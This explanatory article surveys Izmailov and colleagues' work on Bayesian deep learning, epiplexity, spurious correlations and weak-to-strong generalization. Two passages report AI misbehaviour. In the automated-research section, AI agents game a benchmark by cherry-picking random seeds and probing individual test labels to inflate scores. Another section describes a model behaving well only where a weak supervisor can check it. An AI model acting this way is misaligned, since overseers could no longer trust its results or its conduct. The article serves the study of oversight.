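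Augmentation is only one possible cause of the effect. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced it separately with augmentation, with careful selection of cleanly labelled images, and with the prior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits the training data. These results counter the claim that Bayesian averaging is inherently poor. They also support part of Wenzel and colleagues' point, since the standard model, with augmentation as it is normally used, did misrepresent the data.

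### Dead pixels and covariate shift

The table's corrupted-image results are harder to explain away. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. Image corruption is a form of covariate shift, a setting where people often recommend Bayesian methods. On heavily pixelated images, the HMC average scored 44%, compared with 69% for a single conventional network.

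Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure with the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero. A unit in the network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on a corner pixel never affects a prediction during training. Every value of that weight fits the data equally well. The likelihood therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior:

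p(w_corner | D) = p(w_corner)

HMC correctly draws this weight at random from the prior. Conventional training usually adds a penalty on large weights, and because nothing else changes this weight during training, the penalty shrinks it to zero.

The difference appears once the corner pixels light up. Suppose noise sets 100 such pixels to 0.5 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The unit's input then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 in a sampled network, but doesn't shift in the penalized network. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the problem, because the network is not linear. If one sample shifts the input of a rectified unit from 0 to 5 and another shifts it to −5, the outputs are 5 and 0, which average to 2.5. The same unit in the penalized network still outputs 0.

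Dead pixels are a special case of a more general result, which Izmailov and colleagues proved for any fixed linear relationship among the inputs, such as the exact two minutes per mile in the taxi data, and for small image patches in convolutional networks. The samples remain random in any direction in which the training data never vary, so inputs that do vary in that direction disturb the predictions.

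This also explains why deep ensembles and SWAG are more robust to corrupted images. Both build on solutions found by penalized training, which sets the irrelevant weights near zero. Their robustness therefore comes partly from departing from the true posterior, so it isn't evidence that they approximate it well.

The repair that Izmailov and colleagues propose, called the EmpCov prior, changes the prior on the first layer to

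p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that never varies adds nothing to Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε and stays close to zero in every sample. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, particularly on images with added noise. It helped a convolutional network on MNIST much less, and the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

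A system might try to detect unfamiliar images, rather than predict well on them, by using a normalizing flow, a model that learns to assign a probability density to every possible image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. These relations are similar in most images, so a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing.

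### The marginal likelihood and generalization

Bayesian methods also let researchers choose between models without held-out data. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model, with its weights drawn from the prior, would generate the training data. It favours the most constrained model that fits, because a model that could produce many different datasets must give each of them a low probability. This works well for comparing fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for example, scores well on Mercury's orbit because it allowed few other orbits.

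People also use the marginal likelihood to predict which model will generalize best after training. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, the paper that won the ICML award, argue that this is a different question. They start by splitting the marginal likelihood into successive predictions:

p(D|M) = p(D₁|M) × p(D₂|D₁, M) × … × p(Dₙ|D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁, M)

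Each factor is the probability that model M assigns to the next data point after learning from the earlier ones. The first factors depend almost entirely on the prior, and poor early predictions lower the whole product, however good the later ones are.

Suppose a machine prints one of 100 symbols at a time, and the first four are all 7. Under model A, one symbol comes up 90% of the time, but any of the 100 could be that symbol. Under model B, 7 always has a 40% probability.

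| | 1st symbol | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Product of all four | Product without the 1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0066 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0256 | 0.064 |

The marginal likelihood is about four times higher for B, but A gives a 90% probability that the fifth symbol is another 7, compared with 40% for B. Model A predicted poorly at first but improved quickly. In this example, more data would soon reverse the ranking, but if two models end up making identical predictions, the early penalty never disappears. Lotfi and colleagues report that among trained neural networks of different designs, the marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with generalization.

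Their partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, drops the first m − 1 factors and multiplies only the rest:

p(Dₘ, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁, M)

With m = 2, it prefers A by a factor of ten. They found that it tracked generalization better across a range of dataset sizes and worked well for tuning Gaussian processes built on neural-network features.

*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post in ICLR's 2024 blog track, focuses on this remedy and challenges its applicability and effectiveness in deep learning. One weakness is that the remaining factors in the formula still measure predictions made from part of the data, whereas a user wants to know how the model performs after training on all of it. A model that improves late can still lose the comparison, and the result depends on the choice of m.

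### Epiplexity

The slow start that lowers model A's marginal likelihood is also a sign that it had something to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Izmailov coauthored, uses this kind of improvement to measure data instead of models. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. The formal definition uses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a computing budget, counting both the model and whatever it leaves unpredicted. Epiplexity is the information in that model, and "time-bounded entropy" is the unpredicted remainder.

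A rough estimate is the area under the training-loss curve above its final value. If the loss on four successive batches is 5, 3, 2 and 2, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. Random characters might keep the loss at 5 throughout, which gives zero because they contain nothing to learn, even though they are hard to predict. Highly repetitive text also scores low, because the loss drops almost immediately.

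Finzi and colleagues found that running a fixed program on existing data can add epiplexity, although classical information theory implies that it cannot meaningfully add information. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules for updating a grid of cells produce moving shapes that the rules don't describe. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning how the shapes behave. In other experiments, changing the order of the same data increased epiplexity and improved performance on different tasks, even though the training loss got worse. Epiplexity also correlated with generalization to new kinds of data, and it helps explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task.

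### Misleading cues and last-layer retraining

A network can also learn the relevant structure but not rely on it. The Waterbirds benchmark pairs pictures of birds with backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Networks trained on it do well on average but make many more mistakes on unusual pairings, such as a waterbird on land. One explanation is that they learned to recognize backgrounds but not birds.

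Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by freezing the whole network except its last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision. They then retrained that layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. As a simplified illustration, let the bird feature and the background feature each be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the original last layer compute

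score = 1 × bird + 3 × background

A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so retraining might change the multipliers to 2 for the bird and 0 for the background. The same picture, with the same features, would then score +2.

This retraining matched or outperformed more elaborate methods on such benchmarks. Its success means the frozen layers held usable information about the birds, so much of the original failure lay in how the last layer weighted the features. The method needs some data in which the misleading cue is balanced, and building that data usually requires labels for the cue. Automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 follow-up by Izmailov and others, avoids most of that labelling by retraining the last layer with extra weight on examples that the original network predicted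 poorly.

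## Whether weak supervision can bring out what a stronger model knows

Last-layer retraining works only when some of the data are reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a model's knowledge can be brought out by training when a less capable supervisor provides every label. They expect people to be the less capable supervisors of future AI systems, which could write a million lines of complicated code that nobody could reliably check.

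They think weak supervision may still be enough, because a model that can write complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked. People would then only have to get the model to use what it already knows, a task known as elicitation, instead of teaching it anything new. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk by Burns and Izmailov (2024), Izmailov said that the role of people is "basically to extract that capability out of the strong one". On this view, alignment is partly a problem of generalization. People label the cases they can judge, with some mistakes, and the outcome depends on how the model extends those labels to cases they can't judge.

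### The experiment and its results

No superhuman models were available to test this on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, and its performance served as the ceiling. All the models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

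Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student it trains scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR from ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
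| 22 language datasets | A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a reply to a science question is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

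Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case. The poor result on reward modeling matters most for current practice, because reinforcement learning from human feedback uses reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the technique will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

One weakness of PGR as a measure of elicitation is that it starts from the supervisor's score and doesn't account for what the strong model could do without any supervisor. In the example above, a strong model that scored 80% with a simple prompt and fell to 75% after training would still have a PGR of 50%. Such drops occurred in chess, where some strong students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

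Chess results improved when the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, which then supervised the final student. This "bootstrapping" helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Training the student first on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, helped most on reward modeling, raising PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

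### The confidence loss

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement by letting the student disagree with its supervisor. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy, CE, between the student's predictions and the weak labels, which penalizes every disagreement. They added a second term:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" for the input x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 or 0, with the cut-off set for each batch so that exactly half of it counts as "yes". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

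The formula trains the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own rounded prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the supervisor's prediction alone would have pulled the student down towards 0.3, but this target makes it slightly more confident in "yes".

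With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The researchers had kept the full GPT-4 model and about half the language datasets out of their method development, so overfitting to the tests is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, lowered performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, and didn't help with reward modeling. The method's cut-off also assumes that half the correct answers are "yes", which was true here because the researchers had balanced the datasets. For other problems, they would have to estimate that share, and the method is practical only when there are few possible answers.

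Another experiment tests more directly whether the strong model already had the knowledge. On some of the language datasets, a simple linear classifier trained with correct labels on the strong model's last layer reached 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 78% when the researchers first trained the whole model on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal features, much as in the Waterbirds work. Weight averaging during training gave no improvement.

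### Copying the supervisor's errors

The training objective rewards the student for copying its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Izmailov said in the talk that with unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should end up making the same predictions as the supervisor, so the PGR would be zero.

Burns and colleagues found some of this copying. Students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 20%. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR, but finding that moment requires the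 correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although a larger model should be better able to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues connect this to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), by Stanton, Izmailov and others. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's predictions, and the study found that students are surprisingly bad at this even when they have the capacity. This failure, a defect in distillation, is what lets a student in weak-to-strong training outperform its supervisor.

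*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, in a theoretical setting where the strong model has better internal representations, the student's improvement over its supervisor roughly equals the "misfit", or how far the student's predictions remain from the supervisor's after training. Outside that setting, disagreeing with the supervisor can also lower accuracy. For example, a student might disagree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 25 of 100 yes-or-no questions. It would reach 75% accuracy if it corrected 20 answers and spoiled 5, but fall to 55% if it corrected 10 and spoiled 15.

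How well the student avoids learning its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error. In one test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors from a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce them exactly, and it improved on them very little. When they introduced the same number of errors at random, the student did far better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In another test, they made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This is the strongest evidence against relying on the main results, because the same models and tasks produced almost no gain once the errors were easy to copy.

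*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 blog post, treats the problem in Bayesian terms. If the strong model's hypotheses include "answer as the weak model would", enough weak labels should concentrate the posterior on that hypothesis. One reason this may not happen is that exact imitation can take much more capacity than the weak model itself has, just as emulating an old games console takes a far more powerful computer. The post predicts that a large enough gap between the models, with enough data, will still lead to copying. It proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence. A label might double the odds of an answer from 2:1 to 4:1, raising its probability from 67% to 80% instead of to 100%. The total influence of all the labels would also need a limit, or the strong model would still learn to copy, only more slowly. The formal details are unfinished, but the proposal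 addresses the right problem because it doesn't rely on the strong model failing to fit its training data.

*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* reaches a similar conclusion, proving that simple fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits. It also proves that eliciting latent knowledge from a pretrained model is possible, and that a refinement-based method overcomes these limits.

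### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may be easier than the real problem in two ways. One is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small language models. The prompt test suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

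The models' pretraining data also contained human answers to many similar questions. A strong model may have seen people solve such problems correctly, so weak labels only had to point it towards something familiar. For the largest models, five worked examples in a prompt often worked about as well as full training on correct labels. Pretraining data would contain no human examples of superhuman knowledge. The blog post argues that the best human performance in that data may therefore be roughly the method's limit, unless the network's own biases help it do better.

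The researchers' partial answer is an experiment with images. They used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise models trained with DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images. AlexNet scored 56.6% on ImageNet. A classifier using the larger DINO model's features scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of 41.5%. So a strong model can have the relevant knowledge without having seen the right answers in pretraining. But recognizing everyday objects is easy for people, so the result is little evidence about knowledge that no person has.

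The supervisor may also teach the student things it didn't already know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It approaches the question through complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. To the extent that this explains the improvement, some of the gain comes from ordinary teaching, which PGR can't separate from elicitation.

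Human preferences pose a further difficulty. A student that overrules its supervisor on whether a scientific statement is true may be correcting a mistake, but if it does so when learning what people want, it could be substituting its own idea of what they should want. People who don't understand two actions might do better to give the model a general instruction, such as "don't hurt anyone", than to label one action as preferable. That would avoid training on guesses, but the model would still have to apply an instruction learned on tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

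### Behaviour that people cannot check

A student model could learn to behave well only where its supervisor would notice bad behavior. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) calls this deception. In its example, a strong model behaves badly when asked about methamphetamine, a drug it knows about but its supervisor doesn't. The elicitation argument relies on the student's extra knowledge, but that knowledge also lets the student misbehave unnoticed.

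Burns and colleagues do not test for this. Their plan assumes that pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not pretend to be aligned. They say this assumption needs checking. Their experiments also can't show how anyone would detect the problem, because calculating PGR requires correct answers to the hard questions.

They tested whether honest training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. They trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated below a cut-off that ranged from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, up to a rating of about 1500. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the labels had no errors and the models had no reason to deceive anyone.

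In the 2024 talk, an audience member suggested that human feedback would bring diminishing returns as models grew stronger. Izmailov disagreed, because he expects pretraining to give models a good understanding of ideas such as harm and safe code. He conceded that feedback might leave it unclear how a model should generalize, for example if the notion of a harmful action is ambiguous. He said the hope is that some concepts are clear enough to elicit even with imperfect supervision.

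### Automated research on the same problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the original paper, took part, but Izmailov is not an author. The study used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of problem on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing code and findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

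One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with an estimate of the supervisor's reliability on each example. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.9, the supervisor's label is B, and supervisors are right 70% of the time on such examples. A then gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the probability of A is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and the method then updates its estimates. Another method, with a PGR of 0.62, uses a version of epiplexity. It measures how much the loss on each example falls during training and gives less certain labels to the examples the model learned least from.

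The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use the test scores to guide their search. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and others worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

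Results on other tasks are a better guide. The best method, with its settings retuned but its design unchanged, reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse, because it relied on the student's judgments before training, which were poor for code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian one with the PGR of 0.78, so the top-scoring method has apparently not been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the larger model. Even so, the method depended on the student making usable judgments before training,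 as we would expect if the elicitation argument is right.

### Weak supervision for reasoning

With reasoning models such as o1, a weak supervisor can provide the intermediate steps as well as the answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight student on solutions written by a 1.5-billion-weight teacher. The student scored 79.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 80.2% after reinforcement learning, which is more expensive. This closed 94% of the gap between the teacher's score and the reinforcement learning score. But the training used only solutions with correct final answers, and selecting those requires an answer key. When trained on all the teacher's solutions, the student scored 71.2% and closed 58% of the gap. Training on solutions from a still smaller teacher, which scored 32.2%, lowered the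 student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. By the same measure, that student closed 41% of the gap, even though the training had made it worse.

Izmailov is the last author of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of when such training works. Here "weak supervision" means limited or corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning, rather than labels from a weaker model as in the 2023 paper. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for each correct final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues weakened those rewards and compared Qwen models, some with extra pretraining on mathematics, with Llama models.

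With only eight training problems, the mathematics version of Qwen kept improving for about 300 steps before its training reward levelled off, and gained 29.7 points on a mathematics test. A Llama model levelled off after 55 steps and gained 10.8. The researchers argue that the time a model takes to level off predicts how well it generalizes, but this doesn't always hold, since an ordinary Qwen model levelled off at step 170 and gained 32.1 points. Qwen still improved at mathematics and science when the researchers replaced up to 70% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's results deteriorated at 50%, although its training reward hardly changed, which suggests that it was memorizing wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only the mathematics versions of Qwen, and rewarding it for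 being certain eventually made every model worse.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its failure. But unlike Qwen's, its written reasoning in mathematics often failed to support its correct answers, as judged by another language model. To test whether this was the cause, Rahman and colleagues gave a basic Llama model more pretraining on 52 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematics and then trained it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. It then learned from eight problems, from heavily corrupted answers and from majority votes. When they followed the extra pretraining with training on final solutions alone, the model did not learn successfully from eight problems or majority votes.

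These results partly support the elicitation argument, since weak rewards worked best for models that already had the relevant knowledge and used it in their reasoning. But the Llama model needed thousands of worked solutions with correct answers before it could learn from weak supervision. The argument can obscure this requirement, and people may be unable to meet it for superhuman tasks.

Izmailov has continued to work on the question as a safety problem, with a grant from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. In the abstract of his December 2025 seminar at NYU, he lists generalization, pretraining, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as promising research directions for reasoning models. He also connects weak-to-strong generalization with AI security, but doesn't say how far he now expects it to work.
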